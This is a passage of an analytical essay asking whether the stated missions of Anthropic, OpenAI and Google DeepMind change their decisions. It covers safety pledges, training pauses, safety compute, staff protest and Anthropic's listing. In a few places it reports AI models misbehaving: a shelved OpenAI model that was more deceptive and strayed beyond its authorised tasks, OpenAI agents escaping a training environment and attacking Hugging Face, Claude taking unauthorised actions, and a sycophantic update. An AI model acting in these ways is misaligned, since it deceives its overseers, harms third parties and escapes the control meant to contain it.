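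The paper's other example is OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman. He returned four days later, after investors objected and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. An independent review found that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence about the mission. But it showed that directors with full legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last.

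Lévesque concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their structure, and resolve any conflict in favour of their finances. Her comparison can't isolate the effect of structure, because the companies differ in many other ways. Google, for example, can pay for AI research out of advertising. One clear case of a company putting its mission ahead of its finances would be enough to refute her claim about every conflict. If her defenders counted any such sacrifice as an investment in the company's reputation, her conclusion would fit every result, just as the missions do.

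### Promises and refusals at Anthropic

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy supports Lévesque's view. In the original 2023 version, the company promised not to train or release models beyond a given level of danger until it had safeguards to match, and to pause if necessary. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors carried on.

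His argument is reasonable, because a careful company that drops out lets less careful ones set the pace. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it gave up the promise as powerful models brought the company closer to having to keep it. As Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* concludes, the change suggests that its leaders saw falling behind as the greater risk, and a purely commercial company would have made the same change.

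In the same month, however, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of Claude, because it would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to every business that works for the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, although it said the agreement contained similar limits.

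This decision meets the conditions better than any other. The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but the government's retaliation put much more at risk. Outsiders can confirm the refusal because the government complained about it publicly. Anthropic also benefited somewhat from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, but the company earns most of its money from businesses. Anthropic did not object to military work in general and later tried to reach a new deal with the Pentagon.

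The case of Mythos Preview is less clear. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations got access first so that they could repair their systems. Amodei later wrote, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't check this, because only Anthropic knows how large its lead was, although the decision not to sell the model was public.

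Anthropic may have had other reasons. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked it not to widen access to Mythos, partly because of the hacking risk and partly because officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The request came after Anthropic's own decision, so it can't have caused it, but it may explain some of the delay. A company short of computing power also has a commercial reason to start with a few customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, or the practice may be ordinary prudence for any company with such a model.

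On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace METR found, Anthropic's capability index rises by about 3 points in six weeks. The delay should set the company back by less than that, since reinforcement learning and better algorithms can still improve existing models.

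Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone also decides when its security is good enough. Its September and November models had come out as usual. The delay wasn't new either. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The prospectus described the delay as a business risk, and after the listing Amodei presented it as a concession to safety.

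The blog's author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. That is a good reason to accept that there was a delay, but the six weeks, the original plan and the motive are known only from Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could answer much of the objection by letting METR's staff inside the company publish the planned and actual dates.

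### OpenAI's restructuring and a model it shelved

OpenAI changed its legal form because investors required it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that meant to share its findings freely, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its first investment. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that in late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business without the cap. OpenAI did so in October 2025, and two months later SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

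OpenAI's earlier proposals would have left its nonprofit mainly giving out grants. The nonprofit instead kept control, probably in large part because of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to agree to the restructuring.

During the same period OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings. The scholar who noticed this calls it a significant shift. I think it matters less than it seems, because a tax form doesn't bind the directors and the new wording is close to the 2018 charter's. The company's new certificate does bind them, and it requires the board to consider only the mission on safety questions. If the board broke that rule to please investors, that would be much better evidence against OpenAI than the change in wording.

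On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage to Anthropic, which had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. A month later Mowshowitz still considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

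A purely commercial company might have done the same. Businesses don't want software agents that deceive them, so a misaligned model is also a defective product. OpenAI was also under investigation by California's attorney general, after its agents escaped from a training environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. Its behaviour had improved since 2025, when it released a sycophantic update despite its testers' unease, but the improvement could have come from its mission, from experience or from fear of regulators.

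The companies' other pauses in 2026 are just as hard to interpret. According to Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August and expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. Anthropic replied that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later it disclosed that Claude had taken unauthorised actions and that it had paused training in some environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features.

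Both companies had just endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which AI researchers called for a slower pace, and Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. But both companies had also just lost control of some of their agents, and even a company with no mission would have needed to pause to fix that problem.

### What the researchers work on

A company that is serious about safety should spend its scarcest resource, computing power, on it. In one measured week of July 2026, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's research compute. That is much less than most people would guess from the company's public statements, but it covers only one week, and the figure depends on which projects count as safety. Much safety research, such as reading transcripts or designing tests, also needs more staff time than computing power. Other companies don't publish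 a comparable share, so Anthropic could be well ahead of them at 6%. METR's cancelled check of how Anthropic divides its computing power might have answered this.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. Members of a dissolved team may continue its work elsewhere in the company, but several safety leaders also left. These events are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than its mission statement is, although the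 company says foundational research still gets most of its compute.

Google DeepMind's mission is most visible in its scientific research. Its AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists previously had to work out through months or years of experiments. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. DeepMind published the code in 2021 and later offered about 200 million predicted structures free to anyone. Outsiders can confirm these releases, and a purely commercial company would probably have sold at least some of the code or structures to drug makers.

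But when DeepMind published the next version, AlphaFold 3, in 2024, it withheld the code and restricted access, partly to protect the work of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery spin-out that Hassabis had founded. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code six months later for non-commercial use. *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that Isomorphic has since developed its own updated version and has 17 candidate molecules. Isomorphic will start to show a financial return if pharmaceutical companies turn these molecules into medicines.

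The article argues that AI companies invest in science mainly because it improves their models. They are running out of tests that are hard enough, and mathematical proofs suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check them. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, describes science and mathematics as a "playground" that drives innovation in AI. Mark Chen of OpenAI denies that such work is corporate philanthropy and says that his colleagues, many of them former scientists, really care about it. Both motives lead to the same experiments, so a company's choice of subject is weak evidence that its mission affects its decisions. What the company gives away is better evidence, and by that standard DeepMind's mission affected its decisions more in 2021 than in 2024.

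### Hiring and protest

Missions also affect companies through hiring. Few researchers can improve a frontier model, some receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and many care what their work is for. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects some candidates name such a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

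A mission can change what even a purely commercial company does, because ignoring it would make hiring harder. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting state bills on transparency and auditing, but OpenAI attributes its policy positions mainly to what it sees in its own technology.

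Staff pressure has limits. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company that recruits people by warning of a danger will also employ some who conclude that the company is part of it. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly criticised its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

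Employee protest can lose its force over time, as it did at Google. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in 2025, and in the spring of 2026 it signed a new deal with the Pentagon that surprised and enraged some employees, Transformer reports. Employees can also work against a company's mission. At OpenAI in 2023, they threatened to leave to put pressure on the nonprofit's board, while an upcoming sale of their shares depended on the company's survival.

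### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It now has more money to spend on its mission and more reasons to keep revenue growing. It has committed to buying computing power for years ahead, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at roughly $500 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is more than twice the sum of Anthropic's cash in June and the proceeds of the listing.

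Ordinary shareholders can't vote the founders out. The special share keeps its 50.1% of the votes until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. This protects the mission from impatient investors as long as the founders believe in it, but it would also keep the founders in control if they stopped believing in it. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* describes the same concentration of power at SpaceX, and points out that most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. The share price will still affect Anthropic's decisions, because its staff own shares and could leave for a competitor if the price fell far enough.

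When OpenAI paused its training run in August, Heath thought that the market would have reacted strongly had the company been listed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% soon afterwards, on the day Amodei announced a delay to its pretraining. However, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced the many funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay and slightly better evidence that they didn't think it would seriously hurt the company. A decision that noticeably reduced sales would be a harder test of investors' support.

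The prospectus may constrain Anthropic more than the share price does. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the core of the business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that the company won't slow down across the board unless its rivals do. Investors bought shares on those terms, so if Anthropic decided its mission required it to stop, it would have to abandon the plan it had sold them.

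A stock market listing also gives outsiders new ways to hold a company to its stated mission. In *Coming Soon*, which announces her report, Lévesque (2026) expects companies to have even less incentive to put mission above profit once they are listed, but she sees openings for shareholder activism and securities-law claims. Activists can't outvote Anthropic's founders, though they can propose resolutions and ask difficult questions in public. Gadinis thinks investors' questions will bring out much more information.

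Securities law is the stronger remedy. Investors may sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and regulators may also act against it. For example, investors could sue if the company falsely told them that outside experts test every model before release. They would struggle to sue over a general aim such as benefiting humanity, because American courts usually treat such language as too vague for an investor to rely on. The remedy therefore works best against companies that make exact promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to make fewer of them.
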